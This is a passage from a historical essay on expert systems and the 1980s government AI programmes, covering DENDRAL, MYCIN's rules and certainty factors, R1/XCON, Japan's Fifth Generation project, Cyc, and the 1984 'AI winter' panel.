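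By 1983 this view had appeared in textbooks. Haigh quotes one by Elaine Rich, who counted "intelligence requires knowledge" among the few firm results of AI's first twenty years. Senator recalls a slogan of the period, "in the knowledge lies the power".

This was an argument for building useful programs in narrow fields. A few hundred rules might cover one branch of medicine, but one could not tell from Feigenbaum's figure how many it would take to supply the ordinary knowledge a doctor also relies on.

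### DENDRAL

Feigenbaum and Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel Prize-winning biologist, started DENDRAL in the mid-1960s. In his foreword to a book about the later program MYCIN, Newell called MYCIN the "granddaddy of expert systems", but noted that the Stanford group preferred to give DENDRAL that place.

DENDRAL worked out how the atoms in an unknown organic compound were connected. Its main evidence came from a mass spectrometer, which breaks up a small sample with high-energy electrons and measures the masses of the fragments. Chemists know roughly where different molecules tend to break, so these masses are clues to the structure.

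The program first used the data and its chemical rules to limit which structures were worth considering. It then generated the remaining candidates, predicted the fragments each would produce, and compared the predictions with the measurements. A compound with the formula C₃H₈O makes a small example, because its atoms can form only three stable molecules:

| Candidate | Structure | Mass of the strongest fragment |
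|---|---|---|
| 1-propanol | CH₃–CH₂–CH₂–OH | 31 |
| 2-propanol | CH₃–CH(OH)–CH₃ | 45 |
| Ethyl methyl ether | CH₃–CH₂–O–CH₃ | 45 |

If the strongest measured fragment has a mass of 31, only 1-propanol fits. If it has a mass of 45, two candidates remain, and the program must also compare the weaker fragments.

The first stage mattered because larger molecules have so many possible structures. The formula C₁₀H₂₂O fits 507 alcohols, besides all the ethers. A rule that excludes a whole family of structures before the program generates them saves far more work than one that rejects them individually.

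DENDRAL therefore still searched, as GPS had, but its knowledge of chemistry kept the search small. The team later rewrote much of this knowledge as production rules, or if-then statements, an approach that *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, a history of the Stanford work, traces to conversations between Newell and Feigenbaum in the 1960s. A considerable part remained in ordinary program code, which chemists could not easily inspect. MYCIN's designers wanted to find out whether they could put all of a program's specialist reasoning into rules.

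### MYCIN and backward chaining

MYCIN advised doctors on treating serious bacterial infections. A doctor often has to choose drugs before the laboratory has identified the bacterium, relying on partial evidence such as its shape and how it reacts to a dye called the Gram stain. Work began at Stanford in 1972. Edward Shortliffe, then a medical student, combined the medical knowledge of Stanley Cohen and Stanton Axline with programming ideas from Bruce Buchanan and others.

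The group first considered a program that would check prescriptions and warn about unsuitable ones. It would have needed data from three separate Stanford computers and knowledge of how to choose the right drug. They decided instead to build a consultation program that would ask a doctor questions at a terminal.

MYCIN had about 200 rules in 1975 and almost 500 by 1978. One of them, which van Melle, in *The Structure of the MYCIN System*, uses as a typical example, amounts to this:

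```
IF    the organism is gram-negative
AND   it is rod-shaped
AND   it is anaerobic (it grows without oxygen)
THEN  it is Bacteroides (0.6)
```

Each MYCIN rule included a certainty factor, a number expressing how strongly the evidence supported the conclusion. The rules formed MYCIN's knowledge base. A separate part of the program, the inference engine, selected and applied them.

An inference engine can apply rules forward or backward. Given the rules "if A, then B" and "if B, then C", forward chaining starts from the known fact A, concludes B, and then concludes C. Backward chaining starts with the question of whether C is true. C follows from B, and B follows from A, so the program looks for evidence of A.

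MYCIN mainly used backward chaining. Its starting point was a rule for recommending drugs if some organism required treatment, so it first had to find out whether one did. Van Melle reproduces part of a consultation in which this led through three rules:

1. An organism requires treatment if the infection and the organism's identity are known and the organism is associated with significant disease (1.0).
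2. An organism is associated with significant disease if the sample came from a normally sterile source and the organism is not a contaminant (0.9).
3. An organism is a contaminant if it came from a blood sample, is gram-positive, and somebody added penicillinase to the sample (0.4).

MYCIN had no rule for determining whether anyone had added penicillinase, an enzyme that destroys penicillin, so it asked the doctor. Instead of answering, the doctor could type WHY, and MYCIN would display the third rule in its chain of reasoning. Typing WHY again displayed the second rule, and then the first. Rules suited this kind of explanation because each was a small piece of medical reasoning that a doctor could read and dispute.

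Shortliffe explains in *Details of the Consultation System* how MYCIN decided what to ask. For laboratory results, it asked the doctor first and used rules only if the doctor did not know. For matters of judgment, such as whether an earlier drug had worked, it tried its rules first. An index listed the rules that could answer each question, so the program never had to search them all. To avoid circular reasoning, it ignored any rule that depended on a question it was already trying to answer.

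Little of this reasoning method was new. The Logic Theorist had also worked backward from its goal, and GPS had looked up relevant operators in a table. *Major Lessons from This Work*, the MYCIN team's review of the project, calls it somewhat surprising that such a simple and familiar method was adequate for expert-level reasoning. This is good evidence for Feigenbaum's view, because the main difference from the earlier programs was the knowledge in the rules.

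### Certainty factors

Cohen and Axline seldom called evidence conclusive. They said a finding "suggests" a diagnosis or "lends credence to" it. MYCIN represented these judgments as numbers from −1, meaning the conclusion was ruled out, to 1, meaning it was certain. Zero meant there was no evidence or the evidence was evenly balanced.

Shortliffe gives the example of a rule with a factor of 0.8: if an organism is gram-negative, rod-shaped and aerobic (meaning that it grows in oxygen), then it belongs to the family Enterobacteriaceae. Suppose MYCIN has assigned the three conditions certainties of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.6. It takes the lowest, 0.6, as the certainty of the conditions as a whole and multiplies it by the rule's factor, which gives the conclusion a certainty of 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48.

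If two rules supported the same conclusion with positive factors *a* and *b*, MYCIN combined them as:

*a* + *b*(1 − *a*)

If two rules support the same conclusion with certainty factors of 0.6 and 0.5, the combined factor is 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8. The first factor is 0.4 short of certainty, which is 1, and the second closes half of that gap. The order of the rules doesn't change the result.

The factors look like probabilities but had a different meaning. Shortliffe originally defined a positive factor as the share of existing doubt that a piece of evidence removes. If *P*(*h*) is the probability of a conclusion beforehand and *P*(*h*|*e*) is its probability given the evidence, then the factor is:

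(*P*(*h*|*e*) − *P*(*h*)) / (1 − *P*(*h*))

Evidence that raises a probability from 20% to 60% removes 40 of the 80 percentage points of doubt, so its factor is 0.5.

One difficulty was that the combining formula treats each piece of evidence as independent. A high fever and a high white blood cell count both indicate a severe infection, but they partly reflect the same thing, and the formula counts both in full. Weak evidence also accumulates quickly. Ten rules with factors of only 0.1 combine to about 0.65.

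In MYCIN, a single contrary rule could also outweigh many supporting ones. The program originally added up the evidence for and against a conclusion separately and subtracted the second total from the first. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, another account from the project, describes a case in which eight or nine rules raised a conclusion to 0.999. One contrary rule with a factor of −0.8 then reduced it to 0.199, and MYCIN ignored any conclusion that did not exceed 0.2. In about 1977 the team adopted a new formula for factors of opposite sign, which divides their sum by one minus the smaller of their absolute values. In the same case it gives 0.199/0.2, or just over 0.99.

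A certainty factor could also combine the chance that an organism was present with the danger of missing it. The bacterium *Pseudomonas* often causes fatal infections in burned patients and resists most common antibiotics, so the rules gave it extra weight to make sure that MYCIN considered it. *Major Lessons* concedes that the attempt to justify certainty factors by probability theory was flawed and treats them as rules of thumb. In *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks*, Heckerman and Shortliffe later recommended belief networks, which have a firm basis in probability theory, as a way to overcome many of the limitations of certainty factors.

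These faults did less damage than one might expect. In 1979 William Clancey and Greg Cooper reran ten meningitis cases after rounding the factors in MYCIN's rules to coarser scales. When they allowed only 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1 and the matching negative values, the recommended treatment stayed the same in all ten cases. When they allowed only 0, 0.5 and 1, the list of suspected organisms changed in nine cases, but the treatment changed in three. One drug often works against several organisms, so the list did not have to be exactly right. The result suggests that MYCIN's performance depended much more on which rules it had than on their precise numbers, at least in this field.

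### The blind evaluation of 1979

An earlier evaluation of MYCIN produced encouraging results, but they were hard to interpret because the judges knew which advice came from the computer and disagreed about the best treatment. *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, by Yu, Fagan and colleagues, describes a better test, first published in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* in 1979.

A physician who did not know MYCIN's methods selected ten varied and deliberately difficult cases of infectious meningitis, an inflammation of the membranes around the brain and spinal cord. MYCIN, five Stanford specialists, a postdoctoral fellow in infectious diseases, a resident and a medical student each prescribed treatment from a detailed summary of each case. The people could consult textbooks and had no time limit. The researchers also included the treatment each patient had actually received,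 making ten prescriptions per case.

Eight meningitis specialists from other institutions then judged all 100 prescriptions. They did not know who had written them, or that one of the prescribers was a program. Each judge decided what he or she would have prescribed, and rated every other recommendation as equivalent, an acceptable alternative or unacceptable. The first two ratings counted as acceptable:

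| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings, out of 80 | Cases acceptable to most judges, out of 10 | Cases in which the drugs missed a treatable organism |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Highest-rated Stanford specialist | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Infectious disease fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| The patients' own doctors | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Lowest-rated Stanford specialist | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
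| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

The blind judging is strong evidence that MYCIN's recommendations were in the same range as the specialists', but weak evidence that MYCIN was better than the best of them. It led the highest-rated specialist by two ratings out of 80, from only ten cases. The statistical test showed that the ten prescribers were not all equally good, which is unsurprising given the student's score.

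The judges often disagreed with one another, which helps explain why MYCIN's winning score was only 65%. In one case, four of them prescribed penicillin, as MYCIN had, while the other four wanted a second drug as well and marked MYCIN down. Like MYCIN, the patients' own doctors never missed a treatable organism, but they prescribed two or three drugs in eight of the ten cases, and in six of those eight, one drug or none would have been enough.

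The test covered the whole program, not only its rules. The rules identified the likely organisms and listed the drugs that worked against them. A separate procedure then made the final selection, looking for a small set of drugs that was safe for the patient and worked against all the likely organisms.

### Why MYCIN stayed out of hospitals

The team had planned to test MYCIN on hospital wards but never did. They retired its knowledge base in 1978, the year before the blind evaluation appeared in print. According to *Major Lessons*, they made this decision, despite MYCIN's excellent results, because of what they had learned about introducing such a program into medical practice.

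The evaluation showed only that MYCIN could recommend good drugs once somebody had examined the patient and written a clear summary. Yu and colleagues listed what remained unknown, including whether doctors would accept the program, how it would affect patients, what it would cost and what its legal position would be.

Using MYCIN also took time. Because it had no connection to the hospital's other computers, the doctor had to type in the laboratory results and the patient's history. In van Melle's sample consultation, MYCIN asked around fifty questions before giving a diagnosis. The order of the questions depended on the rules, and a doctor could not interrupt to volunteer an important fact, even when it would have made the next several questions unnecessary.

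At the end, the doctor had advice on one decision about one group of diseases. Senator argues that solving diagnosis brought doctors little benefit, because diagnosis is a small part of their job. That is probably too general, since a good second opinion on meningitis can save a life. But specialists who saw many such cases had less need of the system, and other doctors would have had little reason to learn it because they seldom saw one.

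### R1 and forward chaining

R1, later called XCON, came into daily use much more easily. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon (not the McDermott who had mocked the name of GPS) designed it for the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). DEC's customers could order its VAX computers in a great many combinations, so somebody had to check that each order included all the necessary parts and work out how they fitted together. The first working version did this with 480 configuration rules, and DEC later credited the system with large savings.

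R1 used forward chaining, starting with the customer's order and adding to it until the configuration was complete. MYCIN could work backward because it had a fixed list of possible answers, the names of 120 organisms. R1 had no comparable list of finished computers, and the order already contained most of the facts it needed.

The program repeated a cycle of three steps. It found all the rules whose conditions matched the current state of the order, chose one of them, and carried out, or "fired", the chosen rule. This changed the order, so different rules might match in the next cycle. Three simplified rules, invented for illustration, show the process:

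- Rule 1: If the order includes a disk drive but no controller for it, add a controller board.
- Rule 2: If a board has no place and the cabinet has free slots, put the board in any free slot.
- Rule 3: If a board has no place, the cabinet has free slots and the board is a disk controller, put it in the free slot nearest the processor.

Suppose the customer has ordered a disk drive and forgotten the controller, and all the other boards are already in place:

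| Cycle | Rules that match | Rule that fires | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | The order now includes a controller |
| 2 | 2 and 3 | 3 | The controller is in the slot nearest the processor |
| 3 | None | None | The program stops |

In the second cycle, rule 3 has all the conditions of rule 2 and one more. R1 applied the more specific rule in such cases, because it had presumably been written for an exception. This let engineers add special cases without rewriting the general rule.

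R1 rarely had to backtrack, or undo a choice and try another, because it divided the job into stages in a carefully chosen order. It completed the list of parts before filling the cabinets, and filled the cabinets before planning the floor layout and the cables. Earlier decisions provided the information R1 needed at each stage, and later stages seldom required it to change those decisions. The main exception was fitting boards into a limited space. One arrangement could leave no room for the last board, and R1 might then have to try another.

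Configuring computers suited rules because knowing the right order of steps removed most of the search that had defeated GPS. It also helped that engineers could check whether the parts of a computer fitted together, whereas eight specialists could not agree on how to treat meningitis.

### Knowledge engineers and EMYCIN

Specialists could rarely write down their knowledge as a complete set of rules, so a knowledge engineer had to get it from them. The term "knowledge engineer" came into general use around 1975. In Haigh's account, the engineer interviewed specialists, wrote some rules, and ran the program on test cases. When the program made a mistake, the engineer followed the chain of rules to the source of the error, asked the specialist what was wrong, and changed the rules accordingly.

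Shortliffe did this quickly, which helped keep Cohen and Axline interested, because he could soon show them the consequences of the rules they had stated at each meeting. Some specialists told the team that writing rules had made their own decisions more consistent. But medical judgment did not always fit the format. One specialist asked about a certain kind of skin lesion only if he already suspected *Pseudomonas*, and then treated the lesion as further evidence for it. A rule expressing this needed its own conclusion as one of its conditions. The programmers had to make MYCIN hold back such rules until it had tried all the others.

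The engineers also had to supply facts that no specialist would think to mention. MYCIN needed a rule that male patients are not pregnant. Without it, the program could work through other questions before determining that a rule about pregnancy did not apply.

In principle, each rule was independent, so people could add or change one without considering the others. Some members of the team doubted this. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* reproduces messages they exchanged in February 1976 about the meningitis rules, which Victor Yu was then writing. Many of these rules had factors of 0.2 or less, so they made a difference only in combination. Two factors of 0.1 combine to 0.19, which MYCIN would ignore, but a third raises the total to 0.27. Clancey objected that findings that were meaningful only together belonged in a single rule, where a doctor could judge whether the combination made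 sense. Jan Aikins wondered whether a doctor in Boston could add a meningitis rule without harming the system's performance. She also passed on a warning that specialists elsewhere would probably disagree with Stanford's numbers.

MYCIN's inference engine was separate from its medical rules, so the team could remove the rules and keep the rest. The result was EMYCIN, a shell to which people could add rules about another subject. They used it to build systems such as PUFF, which interpreted tests of lung function, and SACON, which advised engineers on analyzing structures. Companies later sold similar shells.

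EMYCIN could be reused only for problems that resembled MYCIN's. *Major Lessons* recommends it for choosing from a known list of explanations, using one set of data, in a field narrow enough for people to write the rules in a reasonable time. It did not suit continuous monitoring, where conclusions have to change as new data arrive, tasks that require a strict sequence of steps, or even MYCIN's own procedure for selecting drugs. A shell also left the customer with the hardest part of the work, which was finding out what the specialists knew and turning it into rules.

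### Brittleness

Expert systems worked best on the cases their developers had planned for. Senator describes them as brittle, meaning their results became unreliable at or beyond the boundary of their knowledge. This was most dangerous when the program's answer gave no sign that it had reached that boundary.

MYCIN's rules covered blood infections, meningitis and bladder infections, but not pneumonia. Suppose a doctor suspects meningitis in a child with a high fever and consults MYCIN, but the child has pneumonia. The spinal fluid is normal and no bacteria have grown from the blood. MYCIN could not diagnose the pneumonia because it had no rules for it.

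MYCIN begins with its main rule and tries to find an organism that requires treatment. The answers to its questions about the spinal fluid and the blood give no good evidence of one. It has no rule connecting a cough or a chest X-ray with a lung infection, so it never asks about either. Having found no organism to treat, it follows the main rule's alternative instruction and reports that the patient does not require therapy.

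Each step follows correctly from the rules, but the advice is dangerous. MYCIN has found no evidence of the infections it covers and concluded that the child has no infection at all. A medical student who knew much less about meningitis would notice that the child was still ill and look for another cause. Something similar happened in at least one real consultation, in which Stanford physicians started treatment but MYCIN did not recommend any, because it had no rules for infections at other sites.

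Certainty factors could not have prevented this. MYCIN used them to compare the evidence for conclusions already on its list, and the list had no entry for "something these rules do not cover". The team could have added rules about pneumonia, but the same thing might then have happened with an infected heart valve or a liver abscess. Recognizing that a case lies outside a specialty requires some knowledge of what is outside it, and expert systems were practical to build largely because their developers left that knowledge out.

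## The government programmes of the 1980s and what they promised

In the early 1980s, while companies were building expert systems for narrow fields, several governments started computing programmes with much wider aims. These included machines that could hold a conversation, translate between languages or drive across country. Japan's programme came first, and the American and British programmes were largely responses to it.

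### Japan's Fifth Generation project

By the late 1970s Japanese computers were about as advanced as foreign ones, and the Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) wanted Japan to lead instead of catching up. It turned to JIPDEC, a research centre founded jointly by government and industry. From 1979, a committee of professors and company engineers held well over a hundred meetings to decide what the computers of the 1990s should do. They called these machines the fifth generation, because the first four had used vacuum tubes, transistors, integrated circuits and very large-scale chips. In a draft *Review of Feigenbaum and McCorduck* (1983), John McCarthy saw the project as one of Japan's attempts to break the habit of copying.

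JIPDEC's *Preliminary Report on Study and Research on Fifth-Generation Computers 1979-1980* (1981) starts with Japan's social problems. Factories had become more productive, but farming, fishing, distribution and public services had hardly changed. The country supplied about 15% of its own energy and almost none of its own oil, and its population was ageing quickly. The committee hoped that better computers would help with these problems if ordinary people could use them. The new machines would therefore accept speech, pictures and everyday language, write programs from a description of what the user wanted, and learn and draw inferences as people do. Their intelligence would "approach that of a human being". The committee planned systems for translating, answering questions, and understanding speech and images, and wanted complete prototypes in 1990.

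The project's original plan also called for a prototype with about 1,000 processors that could make between 100 million and a billion logical inferences a second, according to an overview by Koichi Furukawa, a computer scientist who had worked on the plan. Kahaner (1993) reproduces the overview in *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary*.

A logical inference, in this sense, is one step in running a program written in a language such as Prolog. The program consists of facts and rules. Suppose it contains the facts that Tom is Mary's parent and Mary is Ann's, and a rule that a parent's parent is a grandparent. To find out whether Tom is Ann's grandparent, the computer makes three inferences, matching the question to the rule and then each of the rule's two conditions to a fact.

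The target therefore measured speed, not ability. A machine could make a billion inferences a second and still be unable to follow a conversation if nobody had found the right facts and rules for it. Speed alone would also do little about the combinatorial explosion.

#### What the project built

In 1982 MITI and private companies set up the Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT), a research centre in Tokyo. Its researchers first built a workstation for Prolog and wrote its whole operating system in a version of the language. They then found that Prolog had no built-in way for many processors to work at once. Kazunori Ueda, one of the researchers, designed GHC, a language in which a program commits to one rule and discards the alternatives. Processors can then work side by side without undoing one another's choices, but a programmer who wants to try several alternatives has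 to write that search explicitly.

By the early 1990s ICOT had parallel machines with about 1,000 processors. In *General Report of the FGCS Follow-on Project*, Uchida (1994) describes programs whose speed rose almost in proportion to the number of processors they used. This was hard to achieve because the branches of a search vary unpredictably in size, which makes it difficult to keep all the processors busy. One of the programs, a theorem prover, settled some open problems in a branch of algebra. Another, Helic-II, used the penal code and earlier cases to predict the possible judgments in a criminal case.

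None of this amounted to the conversational machine promised in 1981. A MITI committee concluded that the results had academic merit but were too far from the market's needs for companies to sell them within a few years. The software was also hard for anyone outside ICOT to use, because the main programs ran only on ICOT's own machines.

That special hardware soon lost its speed advantage. Furukawa expected a circuit board in 2000 to make 20 million inferences a second, 100 times as many as a board in ICOT's parallel machine, which implies about 200,000 for the ICOT board. By 1994 ICOT had a new compiler that let ordinary computers run its language. Uchida reports speeds of 2 million inferences a second on a Sun workstation and 3.7 million on a DEC workstation. An ordinary processor was by then perhaps ten times as fast as one of ICOT's special-purpose boards, although a thousand of those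 boards together were still faster.

#### The evaluations of 1992

In June 1992 foreign researchers came to Tokyo for a workshop to judge the project. The Israeli computer scientist Ehud Shapiro (1992) compared it to "well-orchestrated psychological warfare" against the two MITI officials present, as one logic-programming specialist after another praised the project and asked for ICOT to be extended. The speakers gave their highest praise to GHC and the operating system. Most thought the hardware would matter less in the long run, and some called the investment in it a mistake. Their criticism of the hardware deserves more weight than their praise, since many of them worked in the field the project had made prominent, and Shapiro had designed one of the languages from which GHC developed.

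Bibel (1992), in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, judged the project's economic impact so far to be "probably close to zero". He thought economic impact was an unsuitable test for basic research, which might bring economic benefits many years later, and complained that the public had mistaken a vision of the future for the project's final targets. The mistake was understandable, because the 1981 plan listed translation and speech understanding among the research themes and set a date for the prototype. By 1987, Kazuhiro Fuchi of ICOT was describing the project more modestly in *The FGCS Project and Machine Translation Systems*, as a source of basic technologies for future systems.

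The Japanese government spent about 8 billion yen on the Fifth Generation project in the first three years, 22 billion in the next four and 25 billion in the last four. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa 1993) gives the total as 54.15 billion yen, or about $417 million. MITI had planned for ten years, extended the project to eleven, and then funded two more on a much smaller scale to adapt the software to ordinary computers. ICOT's staff fell from 90 to 40, and the number of people working for it through other companies from 500 to 50. ICOT was due to close in March 1995. A *New York Times* article of June 1992, quoted on Thayer Watkins's website, listed the training of hundreds or perhaps thousands of engineers among the project's benefits.

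### Feigenbaum and McCorduck's case for American spending

Most Americans who heard of the Japanese project in 1983 heard it described as a threat. In *The Fifth Generation*, published that year, Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck argued that Japan could overtake the United States in computing as it had in televisions and motorcycles. They wanted "a kind of space shuttle program for the knowledge systems of the future", as Haigh quotes them in *Communications of the ACM*.

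Feigenbaum and McCorduck rested much of their case for an American Fifth Generation on defence, as a hostile review in The New York Review of Books shows. They reported that a Pentagon official had offered to fund the project if somebody could think of a good military use for it. They argued that computers would manage electronic warfare, that precise weapons would save money because armies would need fewer of them, and that the Defense Department needed to be able to shape the technology for its own purposes. They also warned against losing the technology to Japan, which they thought had a casual attitude to technical secrets. The book promised civilian benefits too, including a robot to look after old people and listen to their stories, but the reviewer, who taught at MIT, found no serious argument for public money apart from defence.

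Feigenbaum had a financial interest in a national programme in "knowledge systems" because he had co-founded Teknowledge and IntelliCorp, which sold expert-system software. The review mentioned the companies, so the connection was public. His interest does not make his argument wrong, but he was a poor judge of how urgent the spending was. Phillips (1999), in *If It Works, It's Not AI*, an MIT thesis on AI companies, concludes that the book raised interest and directed money into AI research, and that its fears of Japanese superiority proved unfounded.

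Japan's spending also looks less alarming in hindsight. Its government spent about $417 million over eleven years. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, had already spent around $500 million on computer research by 1983, according to the review. Nobody could have known Japan's total at the time, but the United States did not start out behind.

Feigenbaum later led an American panel that visited 19 Japanese sites in March 1992, and *Knowledge-based systems in Japan* (Feigenbaum, 1993) is based on those visits. In a talk that the Stanford University News Service reported in 1994, he said that Japanese companies had mastered expert systems and made them part of their industrial operations. His example was Sekisui, which estimated that it was saving about $8 million a year. These companies had succeeded with the narrow programs described in the previous section, which were far from having intelligence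 close to a person's.

### Strategic Computing and the autonomous vehicle

DARPA started its Strategic Computing Initiative in 1983 and won support in Congress by promising direct military applications. According to Alex Roland and Philip Shiman, whose history of the initiative Haigh relies on, the programme assumed that existing methods for expert systems, language and vision were ready for large-scale use and needed only better hardware, which DARPA would also pay to develop. In 1955, the organisers of the Dartmouth meeting had held almost the opposite view, that the main obstacle was writing the programs.

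DARPA chose a self-driving land vehicle as one of its test cases. This was a demanding test because the vehicle had to recognise a road under changing light, decide where to go and react to obstacles without pausing for long calculations. It also had to work out what was in front of it from a camera or other sensors, whereas an expert system can wait for a doctor to type in the symptoms. If the programme's assumption had been right, faster computers should have made it possible to combine these abilities fairly quickly.

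DARPA abandoned the vehicle at the end of 1987, because of budget cuts as well as technical failure. The programme had better results in speech recognition, and DARPA had funded vehicle research at Carnegie Mellon that later projects could build on. But DARPA's leaders did not try to rescue the original plan. Roland and Shiman write that they "elected simply to sweep Strategic Computing under the carpet" and turned to high-performance computing. The new goal was numerical calculation, which computers had been good at since the 1950s.

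### Alvey, MCC and Cyc

Britain responded to Japan with the Alvey programme, which began in 1983 and was funded by government and industry. It covered expert systems, chip design, software engineering and speech technology, and also tried to teach companies what these could do. According to a textbook that Muehlhauser quotes, the Alvey report restored the funding that Britain had cut after Lighthill's survey. Phillips finds that the research led to new companies less often than in the United States, and blames Britain's less favourable business climate. The number of new companies is an incomplete measure of the programme, since established firms could also use its results.

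The American response included the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), a consortium of companies formed to keep the country competitive. MCC researched chips, AI and how people use computers. Its most ambitious project was Cyc, led by Doug Lenat.

Lenat wanted to give a computer the everyday knowledge that expert systems left out, such as the fact that a toy box does not fit inside a writing pen. Each team building a new program had to supply thousands of such facts again. Lenat planned to write them down once, in an enormous network of linked concepts. He estimated that this would take about 2,000 person-years. After that, the system would know enough to learn the rest from books and newspapers, and might even invent new heuristics.

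Haigh writes that Lenat got 400 researchers and more than $500 million from MCC, but these figures probably describe the whole consortium. Four hundred people would have completed Lenat's 2,000 person-years of work in five years, and about twice that by 1994, when Cyc left MCC. Cyc, only one of MCC's activities, would also have cost more than the entire Fifth Generation project. For the consortium as a whole, $500 million spread over 400 people and eleven years comes to about $114,000 per person per year, a reasonable cost for a research organisation of that size.

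Cyc never reached the point where it could learn everything else on its own, partly because its developers could not make a single knowledge base consistent. For example, "People cannot fly" is true in a conversation about birds and false in one about airlines, so a program has to identify which sense applies before it can use the fact. A private company took over the project in 1994, and the collection grew to 30 million rules. Feigenbaum had thought a few hundred rules would be enough to match a specialist. The difference suggests roughly how much larger the problem of everyday knowledge was, although rules in the two systems are not equivalent.

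### The 1984 panel and the phrase "AI winter"

Some AI researchers expected trouble while funding was still plentiful. In 1984, a panel at the field's American conference in Austin, Texas, discussed whether expectations had risen too far. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) is the transcript. Drew McDermott of Yale, who had mocked the name of the General Problem Solver eight years earlier, opened the discussion by describing "deep unease" among researchers who had been in the field for more than about four years.

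McDermott sketched a worst case for 1989 in which the government programmes failed, companies lost interest and nobody could get money for AI. He said that some people called this the "AI Winter", a play on "nuclear winter", the severe cooling that scientists feared would follow a nuclear war. He did not think the scenario very likely, "nor even a milder version of it", though later writers often quote it as a prophecy. He said he wanted researchers to discipline themselves and educate the public so that it would not happen.

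Roger Schank, also of Yale, was more worried. Large companies were setting up AI groups, but there were too few trained researchers to staff them, so some groups consisted of people who had read a book on the subject. Schank expected these groups to disappoint their employers, whose presidents would then complain to the Secretary of Defense. He also admitted that ten years earlier he had told a colleague, Eugene Charniak, that he could achieve his aims in ten years, and he now thought fifty might not be enough.

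John McDermott, the designer of R1, doubted that disappointment would do much harm. In his experience, the people who paid for AI systems were cautious, and he often had to suggest more ambitious uses to them. He thought customers whose systems made mistakes would simply become better informed. A member of the audience asked for examples of successful expert systems besides R1. McDermott named several, but conceded that he did not know how much the companies used most of them or how much money they saved.

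Ron Ohlander of DARPA expected a shake-out among the makers of AI machines and expert systems "in the not too distant future". He thought government funding would continue and probably grow, because enough projects would succeed to make up for the failures. He did not think anyone could do much to prevent a downturn.

### The worst case and what happened by 1992

| Drew McDermott's worst case | What had happened by 1992 |
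|---|---|
| Strategic Computing collapses as its vehicles "fail to roll" | DARPA had dropped the land vehicle and turned to numerical computing, but speech recognition had progressed well |
| The Fifth Generation goes nowhere and Japan's government leaves computing at once | The project had almost no economic effect, but MITI had extended it and was starting another computing programme |
| Every start-up company fails | Many had failed or shrunk, but some survived |
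| Texas Instruments, Schlumberger and all other large companies lose interest | Many companies had given up, although DEC still had staff maintaining its expert systems in 1989 |
| Nobody can get money for anything connected with AI | DARPA's interest had moved elsewhere, but government support did not disappear, and in South Korea it rose |
| Everybody renames their research projects | Some researchers worked under names such as "machine learning" and "pattern recognition" |

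McDermott was right about the direction of events in every part of his scenario, but he had deliberately described a total collapse, and the real one was partial. Haigh therefore overstates the match when he writes that by the end of the decade the disaster was taking place just as McDermott had described it. The clearest difference was in Japan, where the government neither left computing nor stopped paying for the Fifth Generation after the first ten years.

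Fear of the word "AI" was only one cause of the change of names. Haigh himself explains that textbooks and university courses had come to define the field as work with symbols and rules. People who studied neural networks used other labels partly because AI researchers had excluded their subject, and they might have done so even if funding had continued.

Of the panel's forecasts, Schank's came closest to explaining what went wrong in business. Haigh argues that the expert-system market failed mainly because companies struggled to find and keep people with the necessary skills. Ohlander correctly predicted the shake-out but was too hopeful about his own agency. John McDermott had expected disappointed customers to learn the technology's limits and keep using it, but many stopped once they had learned them.

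### Whether the boom was about human-level AI

Early forecasters had promised machines that could do any human work. The boom of the 1980s may not have involved such a promise. Muehlhauser argues that it was mainly about useful programs for narrow tasks. In a collection of published forecasts, he found only three individual predictions of human-level AI from 1971 to 1992, two by the roboticist Hans Moravec and one by the AI researcher David Waltz. All three extrapolated the growth in computer power to the point where it would match an estimate of the brain's, and had little to do with expert systems.

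Press coverage from the time mostly supports him, if one reads past the opening paragraphs. A 1982 *Fortune* article opened with the question of whether researchers were close to genuine machine intelligence, then described how hard it was to make even simple programs work and ended with a warning about the first-step fallacy. In 1984 the same writer called expert systems the biggest technology craze since genetic engineering, but thought they would improve on human experts only in a few specialised jobs. According to *The New York Review of Books*, *Newsweek*'s July 1983 cover story on the Japanese project focused on robot weapons and battlefield advisers.

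Researchers were also fairly restrained. Boden (1983), in *Impacts of Artificial Intelligence*, expected solid progress in several areas over the next decade, whether or not the Fifth Generation project succeeded. B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State University told the 1984 panel that AI researchers had frightened him only five years earlier by talking of cloning the human mind. He now complained of a different mistake, the belief that a simple design could do anything if given 30,000 rules.

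Some outsiders thought expert systems were already something like strong AI. Schank told the panel about a property developer with a doctorate in biology who wanted to build an industrial park for expert-systems companies. The developer believed that an expert system contained everything somebody knew and was "just like a person". When Schank said that nobody could do that yet, the man replied that this was what expert systems were. A count of published forecasts would not include beliefs like his. One anecdote cannot show how common they were, but it shows how an investor could put money into narrow programs while expecting general ones.

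The count also omits the Fifth Generation, whose aims fit Muehlhauser's description less well. JIPDEC wrote of machines "similar to artificial brains" and of intelligence close to a person's, and planned to include sight, speech, language and learning in a single family of computers. These aims were much broader than configuring VAX computers but fell short of strong AI, because the committee saw the machines as assistants to people and did not say that they would be able to do all intellectual work. The planners set their targets in processors and inferences per second.

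Cyc is the strongest evidence that the aims of these projects were not purely commercial. A program that knew what everyone knows, read for itself and invented its own heuristics would have removed several obstacles that had defeated earlier attempts at general intelligence. But Lenat estimated only the amount of work required, not when a machine would match a person.

Muehlhauser is therefore right about most of the commercial boom, in which companies bought programs to configure computers or give specialist advice, but less right about the government programmes, which promised a range of human abilities that no expert system had. Their planners assumed, as Simon had in his forecasts, that methods which had worked on small, well-prepared problems would soon work on large, untidy ones. They did avoid his mistake of giving a date for a machine that could do everything.

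## The companies that sold expert systems and why their market shrank

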